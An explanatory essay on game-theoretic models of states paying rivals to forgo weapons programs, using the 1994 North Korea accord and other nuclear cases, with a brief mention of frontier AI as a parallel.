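# Paying a Rival State Not to Build: Concessions for Restraint, from Nuclear Weapons to Frontier AI

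## Why a state might pay a rival not to build a weapon

In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its nuclear reactors and an unfinished plant for extracting plutonium, which it could have used in bombs. In return, the United States promised to arrange two 1,000-megawatt power reactors of a different type, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*. KEDO, the organization that took on the reactor project, says the deal also promised North Korea 500,000 metric tons of heavy fuel oil a year.

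This was a restraint deal, in which one state (the payer) gives another (the builder) concessions, meaning anything of value, and the builder forgoes a weapons program for as long as the concessions continue. A government that leads in frontier AI (the most capable general AI systems of the day) could offer the same kind of deal to one that is behind.

It is not obvious why either side would keep such a bargain, since no court or police force stands above states to enforce it. North Korea could have burned the oil and then restarted the reactors. The United States could have stopped the shipments once the danger seemed to have passed. In *Letter of Assurances in Connection with the Agreed Framework*, Clinton (1994) could pledge only "the full powers of my office", and Congress controlled the money. It is also odd that the stronger state would pay the weaker one. Political scientists have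 explained both puzzles by treating conflict as a form of bargaining.

### The range of settlements that both sides prefer to war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) built a theory on the fact that fighting destroys things. Both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement a war would end in, so Fearon set out to explain why they sometimes fail to.

Suppose two states dispute a good worth 1, such as a territory or influence over a region. If they fight, the builder takes everything with probability p and the payer takes everything with probability 1 − p. Each side also loses c from the fighting, whoever wins. (The losses can differ, but we treat them as equal for simplicity.) War is then worth p − c to the builder and 1 − p − c to the payer. The builder prefers any settlement that gives it more than p − c to war, and the payer prefers any settlement that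 gives the builder less than p + c. The bargaining range is the set of settlements between those two points, which both sides prefer to war.

If two states have even odds of winning a prize worth 1, and each loses 0.1 by fighting, war is worth 0.4 to each. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gives the builder between 0.4 and 0.6.

A lopsided balance of power moves this range without closing it, so a much stronger state may still want a deal. In *Review of United States Policy Toward North Korea*, a study for President Clinton, William Perry (1999) concluded that the United States and its allies would "swiftly and surely win" a second Korean war, but that hundreds of thousands of people would probably die in it. In the terms above, North Korea's p was close to zero and c was enormous on both sides.

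One reason wars still happen is that states hide what they know about their own strength and resolve, because bluffing can win better terms. If both sides in the example felt certain of victory, each would hold out for at least 0.9, and no split could satisfy them. A second possible reason is that the disputed good can't be divided, as with a throne. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, answered that even then the two sides could avoid the cost of fighting by drawing lots, with each side's odds equal to its chance of winning the war. The obstacle is that the loser of the draw could refuse to honor it.

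That refusal is an example of a commitment problem, in which a bargain both sides want fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Powell thinks scholars have relied too much on hidden information and too little on commitment, and 1939 supports this view well. Over that year Britain became more certain of what Hitler wanted and moved closer to war as a result. Days before the fighting began, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler.

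### How a coming weapon spoils the bargain

A weapon under construction matters for what it will do later, and states, like people, usually care less about next year than about this one. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a state gives to the next period relative to the present one. At δ = 0.9, a benefit of 1 that arrives next year counts as 0.9 today, and one that arrives the year after counts as 0.81. A benefit of 1 every year forever, starting this year, adds up to 1/(1 − δ), which is 10.

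Suppose now that the two states divide the good again every year, and that a war would permanently settle who holds it. The good is worth 10 in total over all years. Each side still has an even chance of winning, and war still costs each side a tenth of the total, or 1. War is therefore worth 4 to each state, while a permanent even split would be worth 5, so the two should find it easy to keep the peace.

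Then the builder starts on a weapon that will raise its chance of winning from p = 0.5 to p′ = 0.8 next year. The power shift, p′ − p, is 0.3. Once the weapon exists, the builder can expect 7 from a war (8, minus the 1 lost by fighting), so it will accept no less than 0.7 of the good each year, leaving the payer at most 0.3. Even if the builder hands over the entire good this year to keep the peace, the payer gets at most 1 now plus 0.9 × 3 later, or 3.7. Attacking today is worth 4 to the payer, so it attacks.

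This is preventive war, an attack made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. It leaves each side with 4, whereas a lasting even split would have given each 5. The builder would gladly promise to keep taking only half, but both sides know that it would have little reason to keep that promise next year, when it is stronger.

Powell's general rule for such cases is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus that peace creates. In the example the surplus is 2, because the stream is worth 10 and each side could secure 4 by fighting. The builder's prospects from war rise from 4 to 6.3 (7 discounted by a year), a jump of 2.3, which exceeds the surplus. A weapon that raised p only to 0.7 would leave room for peace, since the payer could then get as much as 4.6 without fighting. The speed of the shift also matters, because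 even the full rise to 0.8 would leave room for peace if it came in equal steps over three years and the payer enjoyed the whole good in the meantime.

Fearon's earlier model is more pessimistic because the rising state sets the terms every period and keeps the whole surplus. The declining state attacks whenever δp′ − p is greater than c(1 − δ)², where c is here its total cost of war. This condition holds easily with the numbers above, and still holds for the milder weapon that raises p only to 0.7. The danger of a weapons program therefore depends partly on who will be able to dictate terms afterwards, which neither side can tell by counting warheads.

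The payer here is the declining state in Fearon's account. It fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no attack. His example is the Gulf War of 1991. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to take Saudi Arabia, it would never have invaded the United States, but it would have had great leverage over the price of oil.

There is less evidence that this logic starts wars by itself than the algebra might suggest. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power. Russia could in principle have offered to restrain itself in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks the offer was not worth making because it would have been plainly unenforceable. He concludes that fear of Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to run risks, but probably did not cause the war on its own.

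### The weapon itself as something to bargain over

In these models, power shifts for reasons outside the states' control, such as population growth or industrialization, and the states can only react. A weapons program is different because a state chooses whether to have one. If the builder in the example doesn't build its weapon, p stays at 0.5 and the even split can stand.

Fearon noted in passing that a rising state may want to limit its own new strength to avoid being attacked. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) developed this idea in a model where two states bargain over two periods, and each offer divides both the disputed territory and the military resources that determine who would win a war. He proved that war never occurs in this model, however large or fast the coming shift in power. The rising state gives up capabilities today, which limits what it can demand later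 and makes its promise believable, because it no longer has the means to break it.

States have limited their own arms in a fair number of historical cases. Choiseul, France's foreign minister in the eighteenth century, held the French navy to two-thirds the size of the British one to avoid provoking an attack. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States scrapped warships, including some still under construction, although it was on course to overtake the Royal Navy. Chadefaux suspects that many more such bargains have left no trace, because a state that expects trouble may never start the program. This is plausible but nearly impossible to test.

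His proof also relies on assumptions that fit nuclear weapons poorly. It requires that states can adjust their capabilities in small steps, but a first bomb is a jump, and a state cannot hand back knowledge or experience. The two sides may also discount the future differently, and a rising state that cares mostly about this year will resist making large concessions now for the sake of calm later. A state that pledges not to build can also break its promise, for example by restarting a frozen reactor, which gives the payer good reason to spread its concessions over time and hold some back. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel, 2019) models the long run of such an arrangement, with building as a costly choice.

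A state can stop partway to its first bomb. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann uses the term "nuclear latency" for the technical ability of countries that could build a nuclear weapon if they wanted to but have not. The most important step is acquiring a plant that enriches uranium or separates plutonium. Fuhrmann wrote in War on the Rocks that a country with such a plant is perhaps only a few months from a weapon.

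Nuclear latency, the capacity to build a bomb without yet having one, gives a state something to trade for concessions. In *Leveraging Latency*, Volpe (2023) found that some states have won concessions from superpowers by threatening to acquire the bomb, but that many others tried this and failed. "The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence," a chapter of Fuhrmann's book, similarly concludes that a state without nuclear weapons can gain security from its nuclear program but faces many obstacles in doing so.

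Most states that could build nuclear weapons have not done so, though estimates of how many could vary. In *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?*, Spaniel (2019) says that more than five times as many states could develop nuclear weapons as have done so, and credits agreements for the difference. A Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) review of Fuhrmann's book lists thirteen countries that reached partial latency, ten that reached full latency and another ten that armed, which is closer to three capable states for every armed one. These counts do not show that the states that abstained received concessions for doing so. Some of their governments may never have wanted a bomb, or may have feared what would happen if they tried to get one.

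### The payer's four options

A state that sees a rival's program coming can threaten to attack, actually attack, accept the weapon, or pay.

Game Theory 101's *Bargaining over Proliferation*, a lecture summary of Spaniel's work, explains that a state need not concede anything to a rival that expects preventive war or finds the weapon too expensive, because that rival will not build anyway. The state has to offer concessions when the rival can credibly threaten to build. The threat is credible because the rival can afford the program and doubts that the state would fight over it. A state may therefore get restraint for free on a weapon so dangerous that it would certainly go to war to stop it, but have to pay for restraint on a less dangerous one.

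Attacking means bearing the cost c, which in Korea would have been appalling. Accepting the weapon avoids that cost, but the payer must then concede more in every later negotiation and maintain the forces to deter a stronger rival for as long as the rivalry lasts. Powell points out that the continuing expense of deterrence can itself make war look better than living with the threat.

The remaining option is payment, which governments dislike admitting to. Perry's review considered and rejected a policy of "buying" what Washington wanted from North Korea, on the grounds that trading material compensation for security would encourage more blackmail there and elsewhere. Yet the same review urged the United States to preserve the 1994 agreement, including its promise of reactors for North Korea. These positions are hard to reconcile unless the objection was to payments that looked like ransom.

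Concessions come in several kinds:

- money, such as the compensation North Korea sought for giving up its missile exports
- fuel, like the heavy oil of 1994
- civilian technology, such as power reactors
- relief from economic sanctions
- normal diplomatic relations
- territory, the usual currency of eighteenth-century diplomacy
- access to something the payer controls, for instance its markets or its most advanced computer systems
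- limits on the payer's own weapons
- a security guarantee, meaning a promise to defend the builder or a promise not to attack it

Concessions differ in how easily the payer can take them back. The payer can stop oil shipments within weeks of a reactor restarting, but it cannot easily take back a province once the other side's troops are in it.

Some concessions also make the recipient stronger, which again raises the commitment problem because the recipient can use its new strength to demand more. In 1939 Stalin wanted a few tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, and the Winter War followed. Fearon says a main reason for the refusal was their fear that Stalin would use the islands to press for more. In later work, which Powell summarizes, Fearon showed that such concessions need not lead to war if each transfer shifts the military balance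 only slightly, because the side giving ground always does at least as well by yielding the next piece as by fighting. War is a greater danger when a single transfer, such as a mountain pass or a river line, shifts the balance sharply.

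## How a deal can leave both sides better off than a weapon

Oil and money strengthen the recipient far less than a mountain pass does, but the recipient can still take them and build the weapon. In 2009 President Obama urged Iran to accept concessions in return for ending its nuclear program. William Spaniel, a recent political science graduate, thought the offer must be a ploy. The theories he had learned held that power drives concessions, so a strong state has no reason to bargain with a weak one. In *Bargaining over the Bomb*, Spaniel recalls setting out to prove that such diplomacy was doomed and finding that the mathematics showed it could work.

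### The resources that building uses up

A weapons program consumes resources that neither side gets back. The first American bomb required 130,000 workers, about as many as the country's car industry employed at the time, according to Spaniel's *Arms Negotiation, War Exhaustion, and the Credibility of Preventive War* (2015). The Soviet project that followed involved roughly one in 400 Soviet citizens.

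A bomb may cost less than the systems needed to use it. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, estimates that the American nuclear weapons program has cost more than $5.8 trillion, including storing waste and dismantling old weapons. Only 7 percent of that went on developing, testing and building bombs and warheads, while 56 percent went on putting them on aircraft, missiles and submarines. A small state would spend far less than a superpower in an arms race, but it too may need missiles and a chain of command before a bomb improves its bargaining position. The build cost, k, should include everything the builder must spend to get that improvement.

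If the builder abstains, the resources it would have spent on the weapon remain available, and the two states can share the saving. The payer gives the builder a little more than the weapon would have gained it, net of the weapon's cost. This can still be less than the payer would have to concede to an armed rival. Both states are then better off than if the builder had built the weapon.

*Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, uses this logic to help explain why President Kennedy's 1963 forecast was wrong. Kennedy thought there might be 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but in 2012 there were nine. The post treats such deals as one cause among several, a weaker claim than Spaniel's that agreements explain the gap.

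### A simplified version of the model

In Spaniel's model, two states bargain period after period with no fixed end. The simplified version below still reproduces his main results.

Each year the two states divide a good worth 1, and the payer offers the builder a share x. The builder can reply in three ways:

- accept x, in which case the two face the same choice next year
- fight, which settles the division permanently
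- keep x and spend k on the weapon

The payer can see construction begin and may attack before the weapon is ready. If it does not attack, the builder's chance of winning a war rises from p to p′ the next year and stays there.

War costs the payer c_A and the builder c_B, both expressed as yearly amounts. A war fought now is therefore worth p − c_B a year to the builder and 1 − p − c_A a year to the payer. The builder pays the build cost k once, which comes to (1 − δ)k a year when spread over all years.

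The running example uses these numbers:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Discount factor, δ | 0.9 |
| Builder's chance of winning without the weapon, p | 0.3 |
| Builder's chance of winning with the weapon, p′ | 0.5 |
| Payer's cost of war, c_A | 0.15 |
| Builder's cost of war, c_B | 0.1 |
| Build cost, k | 0.9 |

The payer is the stronger state, and the weapon would bring the builder up to even odds. Building costs nine-tenths of one year's worth of the disputed good. As in the earlier example, the discount factor makes a steady yearly amount worth ten times that amount in total.

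What the builder will accept today depends on what it would get once it had the weapon. The payer would then offer p′ − c_B, or 0.40, the smallest share an armed builder would accept rather than fight. If the builder could not build the weapon, the payer would offer only half as much, p − c_B, or 0.20.

### The lowest price of restraint

A builder that accepts x every year receives x/(1 − δ) in total. If it instead keeps this year's x and builds, it receives

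x − k + δ(p′ − c_B)/(1 − δ).

The lowest price of restraint, x*, is the offer that makes these two amounts equal:

x* = p′ − c_B − k(1 − δ)/δ.

This is the share an armed builder would get, minus the cost of building the weapon spread over the years in which the builder would benefit from it. In the example, it comes to 0.40 − 0.10, or 0.30. The builder already gets 0.20 of that because of its present strength, so the payer gives up another 0.10 a year in return for restraint.

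At 0.30 a year, the builder gains nothing by cheating. Accepting that amount every year is worth 3.0 in total. Taking 0.30 this year, spending 0.9 on the weapon and collecting 0.40 a year from next year on is also worth 3.0. If the payer offers slightly more than 0.30 a year, the builder does better by keeping the deal.

The payer's alternatives are to offer nothing while the builder builds, or to go to war now. In yearly terms the results are:

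| Outcome | Payer | Builder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint deal at 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Payer offers nothing and the builder builds | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| War now | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

The payer can withhold all concessions for a year without provoking a war. A builder about to become stronger would rather go without them for that year and build, which is worth 0.27 to it, than fight at its present odds, which is worth only 0.20.

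If the builder goes ahead, the two states have 0.91 between them, and the missing 0.09 is the yearly burden of the build cost. The restraint deal recovers all of it, with 0.06 going to the payer and 0.03 to the builder. The payer would pay up to 0.36 before it preferred to let the program run, so any price between 0.30 and 0.36 suits both states. The payer pays only 0.30 because it makes the offers in the model.

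The payer also has a reason to keep its side of the deal. If it stops making concessions, it saves at most 0.30 this year, but it must then concede an extra 0.10 every year to an armed rival, a loss worth 0.9 today. Spaniel explains that dropping the concessions causes the builder to switch to building, which destroys the surplus the two were sharing. This threat works only if the builder can still build, so a deal that also took away that ability would remove the payer's reason to keep making concessions.

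In the simplified version, the punishment depends on the builder treating a missed payment as the end of the deal. Suppose the payer cuts its offer from 0.30 to 0.20. If the builder expects the cut to last, it gets 2.0 by accepting the cut and 2.9 by building, so it builds. If it expects full payment to resume next year, waiting is also worth 2.9, so it is indifferent between waiting and building. That is a weakness, because real payments arrive late for many reasons and a government may find it hard to tell a delay from a default.

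A more patient builder would want a larger concession. If δ were 0.95 instead of 0.9, the builder would care more about the years after it finished the weapon and would want about 0.35 not to build. If δ were 0.8, it would not build even if the payer offered only 0.20, because the cost of building comes now and the benefits come later.

### When the payer gives nothing for restraint

Some weapons are too expensive to be worth threatening. The builder will be content with p − c_B, the share its present strength earns, whenever

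(1 − δ)k ≥ δ(p′ − p).

The left side is the yearly burden of building, and the right side is the yearly gain in strength, discounted because it starts a year late. In the example these are 0.09 and 0.18, so the builder's threat is real. The build cost would have to reach 1.8, twice its actual level, before the payer could ignore the program.

The payer can also get restraint for free if it would really attack to stop the weapon, which is the case when

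δ(p′ − p) > c_A + c_B.

If the payer lets the program run, it gives up δ(p′ − p) a year to a stronger builder. If it attacks, it bears its own war cost and loses the c_B it gains in peacetime, when the builder accepts that much less than its odds of winning in order to avoid a war. In the example, the payer loses 0.18 by waiting, which is less than the two sides' combined war cost of 0.25, so a threat to attack would not be believable.

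Under this rule, a state can get less when the weapon it could build is more powerful. If the weapon raised p′ to 0.55 instead of 0.5, the concession needed for restraint would rise to 0.35. If it raised p′ to 0.6, the other state would attack at the first sign of construction, and a builder that knew this would accept 0.20 and not build. The jump from 0.5 to 0.8 in the earlier example would also be large enough to provoke such an attack, and it led to war only because that model took the shift as given.

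In the range between these two cases, the builder can afford the weapon and the payer would not go to war to prevent it. According to Spaniel, earlier theories predicted that the builder would go ahead. He argues that the payer has a strong incentive to make an offer first.

The payer makes that offer only if

k ≥ δ(p′ − c_B).

This simplifies to the test that one year's payment, x*, must not exceed the build cost, k. If the payer cuts the builder off while it builds, the payer saves x* once. It then pays more every year to an armed rival, and those extra payments, discounted to today, total exactly k. In the example, the build cost is 0.9, well above the threshold of 0.36, so the payer pays. If the weapon were very cheap, the armed builder's terms would be hardly worse for the payer than paying for restraint, so the payer might as well concede nothing during the year of building.

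### How a higher build cost can help the builder

A builder should not always want its weapon to be cheap, even though a cheaper program makes its threat to build more convincing. Changing only k in the example shows this.

| Build cost, k | What happens | Builder's yearly value | Payer's yearly value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Payer offers nothing, builder builds | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Just below 0.36 | Payer offers nothing, builder builds | about 0.32 | 0.64 |
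| Just above 0.36 | Payer pays for restraint | about 0.36 | about 0.64 |
| 0.90 | Payer pays for restraint | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 1.80 or more | Builder has no credible threat | 0.20 | 0.80 |

When the build cost rises past 0.36, the builder's yearly value jumps from about 0.32 to about 0.36. Just below that cost, the builder gets nothing in the first year and has to pay for the weapon. Just above it, a deal becomes worthwhile to the payer, and the builder receives a payment from the start without spending anything. Duck of Minerva illustrates this with a magic wand that could make nuclear weapons cheap. A state that wants to profit from its ability to build should not wave it, because the state needs building to have a cost that it could bear but would rather avoid.

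The payer is indifferent at the threshold, but somewhat higher costs can help both states. Suppose export controls raise k from 0.3 to 0.5. The builder switches from building, worth 0.33 a year, to a deal worth 0.34, and the payer's value rises from 0.64 to 0.66. In *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, a talk at Stanford, Spaniel (2016) argued that international efforts to make building more expensive often leave some states better off and none worse off.

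The builder benefits from a higher k only when the increase crosses the threshold that makes a deal possible. Once the builder is being paid, any further increase in k reduces the payment. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.9 takes the builder from 0.34 back to 0.30 and gives the difference to the payer. A state already being paid not to build therefore has good reason to resist export controls, even though controls may have made its deal possible.

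The size of the jump also depends on how far the payer can cut its offer while the builder is at work. Suppose the payer has to keep conceding 0.20 during that year, perhaps to avoid a crisis. The threshold then falls to 0.18, and the builder gains about 0.02 a year from crossing it, half as much as before. The paradox still holds, but a government would be unwise to plan around it, because the gain is smaller than the likely error in any estimate of k.

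### Why the bargain needs a future

An earlier model shows how much depends on whether the states will meet again. *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament* (Benson and Wen 2010) covers a single round of bargaining. The builder decides whether to arm, and the payer, which cannot see that decision, then either attacks or offers concessions in return for verified disarmament. The payer also does not know whether the builder wants the weapon badly or gets nothing from having it.

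Benson and Wen looked for equilibria, meaning combinations of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing its own. When neither side acts at random, they found three:

- Every kind of builder arms because it expects an attack, and the payer attacks because it expects an armed and dangerous rival.
- Nobody arms, because the weapon costs more than it is worth to any builder.
- Only the highly motivated builder arms, and the payer lives with the risk.

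The payer offers nothing in any of these cases. If the builder knew a payment was coming, it could save the cost of arming and collect the money unarmed. But the payer would then expect it to be unarmed and have no reason to pay. Payments appear in the model only when the builder's behavior is unpredictable, so the payer is unsure whether there is a weapon to buy.

This difficulty disappears if the game continues beyond one round. In a single round, a builder that has not armed by the time the offer arrives can no longer threaten to. In Spaniel's model it can always build next year, and the payer offers concessions to keep it from doing so. The deal also stops the program before the builder spends money on it, whereas in Benson and Wen's model the payer may be buying back a weapon the builder has already paid for.

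### What the model leaves out

A government may want a weapon for reasons other than bargaining, which the simplified version ignores. Benson and Wen allow for such reasons and mention prestige, domestic pressure and leaders' political survival. Suppose that having the weapon is worth an extra 0.1 a year to the builder in the running example. The builder then needs 0.40 rather than 0.30 to hold back, which leaves the payer with 0.60. The payer can get 0.64 by letting the builder go ahead, so it makes no offer. Any extra value above 0.06 prevents the deal. Some payers will also fear the weapon for its own sake, perhaps because of accidents or the danger to an ally, and this raises what they are willing to offer. Both kinds of value are hard for the other side to measure, and both sides have reasons to exaggerate.

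In the model, the weapon also arrives all at once, whereas most military power grows more gradually, through repeated spending on things like ships or railways. In *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts*, Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel (2025) adapted the argument to a rising state that can arm repeatedly, paying each time. They found that a "grand bargain" is possible, in which the declining state makes one generous offer and repeats it as long as its rival arms no further. Both sides avoid the expense of arming as well as the losses of war.

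This bargain works only if a threat of war backs it. By the time the declining state notices a violation, some power has already shifted, so the threat is believable only if many more shifts would follow. War also remains an equilibrium under the same conditions, so the theory cannot predict whether the states will bargain or fight.

Frendem and his coauthors illustrate the idea with Britain and Russia in Central Asia. Britain made limited concessions to Russia in 1873, 1885 and 1895. Russian railways were approaching the Afghan border, and a British War Office study of 1907 warned that with a few more connecting lines Russia could deploy a "practically unlimited" number of men in the region. That year Britain agreed to a much larger settlement covering Afghanistan, Tibet and Iran. The timing fits the theory, but Britain was also worried about Germany and had other reasons to want good relations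 with Russia. The case shows that such a bargain is plausible, but it gives little reason to prefer this explanation to others.

Several other simplifications make the basic deal look easier than it is:

- The payer sees construction begin, so the builder cannot build in secret.
- Conditions stay the same from year to year. In reality a builder may face a closing window, in which it can build safely now but expects to lose the chance later.
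- There is only one builder, so the payer need not worry about other states bluffing their way to a payment.
- Each state acts as a single decision maker. Chadefaux showed that domestic politics and third parties can both prevent states from negotiating over their power, even when nobody is hiding anything.
- The builder knows whether the payer would attack. Spaniel's book relaxes this assumption too, using the case of Iraq, whose Osirak reactor Israel bombed in 1981.

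A deal is available whenever a state's threat to build is credible and the weapon is expensive enough, so it is puzzling when a state builds anyway. Game Theory 101 concludes that explaining the spread of nuclear weapons requires explaining why bargaining failed. Motive and technical ability don't fully explain it, because a state with both could have accepted concessions instead.

Bargaining can fail when the payer is uncertain about the build cost. Suppose the payer does not know whether k is 0.9 or 0.5. An offer of about 0.34 satisfies the builder in either case and leaves the payer with 0.66. An offer of 0.30 leaves the payer with 0.70 if k is 0.9, but if k is 0.5 the builder keeps the 0.30 and builds anyway, leaving the payer with 0.61. The lower offer is the better gamble if the payer thinks the chance that k is 0.9 is slightly more than half. A payer with that belief can sensibly make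 the lower offer and still face a nearly even risk that its rival will build.

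## Whether the paid state will build in secret

A payer can offer large enough concessions and still be cheated if it cannot see what the other state is doing. The simplified model assumed that the payer notices as soon as construction begins. A real state can accept the concessions and work on the weapon somewhere else, as North Korea did when it pursued uranium enrichment while its reactors were frozen under the 1994 deal.

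### Why a lump sum buys nothing

In the running example, the builder wants 0.10 a year for restraint on top of the 0.20 that its present strength earns. Suppose the payer instead hands over the lump-sum equivalent of that extra 0.10 a year, which is 1.0, at the start and asks the builder never to build. If the builder keeps its word, it has the 1.0 plus 0.20 a year, worth 3.0 in total. If it takes the money and builds, it has the 1.0, plus 0.20 this year, minus the build cost of 0.9, plus 0.40 a year from next year, worth 3.9 in total. Cheating gains it 0.9, exactly what building would have gained it without any payment. A bigger lump sum would not change this, because the builder keeps the money either way.

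Instalments give the builder something to lose only if the payer discovers the program before the weapon is ready. Suppose the weapon takes three years to build instead of one. If the payer discovers the program after the first year and stops all concessions, the builder gets nothing for two years, so it will accept about 0.22 a year not to start. If the payer learns of the program only when the weapon appears, the builder collects all three payments and will require about 0.28 a year not to start.

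### How likely discovery has to be

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) models a payer that responds to discovery by attacking. In the first of two periods, the builder secretly decides whether to invest in a weapon that would arrive in the second. If it invests, the payer gets clear evidence with probability p_s, and such evidence never appears otherwise. The payer then either attacks, which stops the weapon, or offers the least the builder will accept.

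Write G for the builder's discounted gain from having the weapon. The prospect of attack deters building when

(1 − p_s) × G ≤ k.

The builder bears the cost k whether or not it is detected, but gains only if it isn't detected in time. If the gain is 10 and the cost is 3, deterring secret building requires the chance of escaping detection to be at most 0.3, so p_s, the chance of detection in time, must be at least 0.7.

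Below that level, neither side can settle on a fixed course. If the payer attacked only on evidence, the builder would always build. If it attacked every time, the builder would never build, and the attacks would be pointless. Each side therefore has to be unpredictable. The formulas in Debs and Monteiro's appendix give the following results when the gain is 10, the build cost is 3 and a war would cost the two states 5 between them:

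| Chance of evidence, p_s | Chance that the builder builds | Chance of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 67% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 60% | 22% |
| 0.7 or more | 0 | 0 | none |

A mistaken war is one in which the payer attacks a state that never started building. This can happen even if nobody misreads the evidence. The payer knows that it would often fail to detect building, so finding no evidence does not settle its doubts.

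Better monitoring reduces both the chance of war and the share of wars that are mistaken. It also makes the builder build more often until p_s reaches 0.7. With better monitoring, the payer is more reassured by seeing nothing, so the builder can build more often before the payer would attack on suspicion alone.

Fearon and Powell showed that a large, fast shift in power can cause a preventive war. Debs and Monteiro point out that most such shifts come from a decision to arm, and that a payer that could see that decision perfectly would deter it by threatening to attack. In their account, a preventive war over a weapons program therefore requires poor information as well as a large shift in power.

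Their condition applies only to a payer that would attack. If war would hurt the payer more than the weapon would, as in the running example, the builder goes ahead even when the payer is watching.

### Watching a program that advances by chance

A government often knows that a rival has a program but not how far along it is. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) gives the Soviet bomb as an example. American leaders knew in the 1940s that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb. According to the paper, they held back from using force partly because they expected success to be a long way off. The first Soviet test, in 1949, dismayed President Truman.

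Bas and Coe later modeled this kind of doubt in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). In the model, a program must pass through two stages. Each period, it has some chance of completing its current stage, and the payer has some chance of learning which stage that is. The model has no restraint deal, so the builder keeps investing.

The payer waits while the program is young, because war is destructive and the weapon may be years away. If it learns that the program has reached the second stage, it attacks at once. If it goes long enough without news, it attacks on suspicion.

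Suppose a program has a 20 percent chance each year of completing the first stage and a 30 percent chance of completing the second. The payer starts certain that the program is in its first stage. After one year without news, it should put the chance that the program has reached the second stage at 15 percent, and after five years at 41 percent. The figure never rises above 58 percent, because a program that entered the second stage long ago would probably have produced a weapon by now, and the payer would know. If the payer attacked after five years without news, it would hit a first-stage program, which is a mistaken war in this model, about three times in five.

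Better intelligence can also help the builder, because a payer that learns the program is still in its first stage will start waiting again, which gives the builder more time. If a very nervous payer facing the same program attacks after a single year without news, raising the yearly chance of news from 10 to 40 percent raises the chance that the builder eventually gets the weapon from 6.5 to 8.8 percent. If the payer attacks only on proof, the same improvement cuts that chance from 81 to 52 percent. Bas and Coe's simulations suggest that better intelligence usually lowers the builder's chance of success, but raises it when monitoring is poor and the payer is impatient.

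Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* summarizes a test of the model that compared American intelligence estimates with the record of attacks on nuclear programs. The test covered 219 cases and counted a program as near success if the estimate allowed for a weapon within four years. States attacked in about 6 percent of the cases near success and in 1.9 percent of the others. They were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed near.

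The timing of the attacks supports the model, but judging from the figures there were a dozen or so at most, and even late-stage programs were usually not attacked. Bas and Coe also had to use American estimates as a stand-in for the beliefs of other possible attackers, such as Israel. The finding about serious consideration of attacks is stronger because it rests on more events.

All of this describes what happens without a deal, and each side weighs an offer against that outcome. Bas and Coe later found that deals are most likely either early in a program or when it seems close to success.

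### When inspections expose the builder to attack

Inspection is the obvious remedy for poor information, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that even a builder that intends to comply may have good reason to refuse it. Inspectors who confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons also learn things that would help their government attack it.

In their model, a deal has to meet two requirements:

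- Transparency: the builder's chance of being caught must be high enough that the reward it stands to lose outweighs what it could expect to gain by cheating.
- Security: the payer must not learn so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep its side of the deal.

Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to verify the builder's promise would also leave the builder exposed. The builder then refuses the inspection, and the payer refuses to pay.

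Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors could learn only about compliance, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting the weapon. The payer would catch any cheating at once and could respond at least as well as if there had been no deal. Even imperfect monitoring would be enough, because the builder gains from the deal and does not want to lose it. On this view, secrecy results from another commitment problem, because the payer cannot promise to ignore what else its inspectors learn.

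After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, while also trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office both concealed the weapons programs and protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at sites connected with Saddam's safety. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

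Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off the 2003 war would have been avoided. That is probably too strong, because Iraq planned to resume its programs once sanctions ended. Inspectors would have had to stay indefinitely, and Washington would have had to believe that they could. The political scientist David Lake, whose argument Duck of Minerva summarizes, blames the war on bias and self-delusion instead. In his view, Washington ignored evidence that the programs had ended, and Saddam misjudged American resolve. If Lake is right, more information might not have changed the decision to invade. The trade-off still explains well why Iraq blocked certain inspection visits.

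The period between the world wars offers a cleaner comparison, because the same governments were negotiating over several kinds of weapon. They agreed to limit large warships, which take years to build and are hard to hide, so they needed no inspectors. They reached no agreement on aircraft or armies. Civilian factories could switch to making bombers, and only intrusive inspection would have revealed the switch. Britain resisted such inspection partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard".

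### Ways around the problem

The two sides can redesign the inspections. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that American and Soviet inspectors be allowed to visit any missile site at any time, then realized that it could not accept this at its own plants. The 1987 treaty eliminating land-based intermediate-range missiles provided for more limited inspections. American negotiators devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Some cheating could have gone unnoticed, but both governments judged the risk acceptable.

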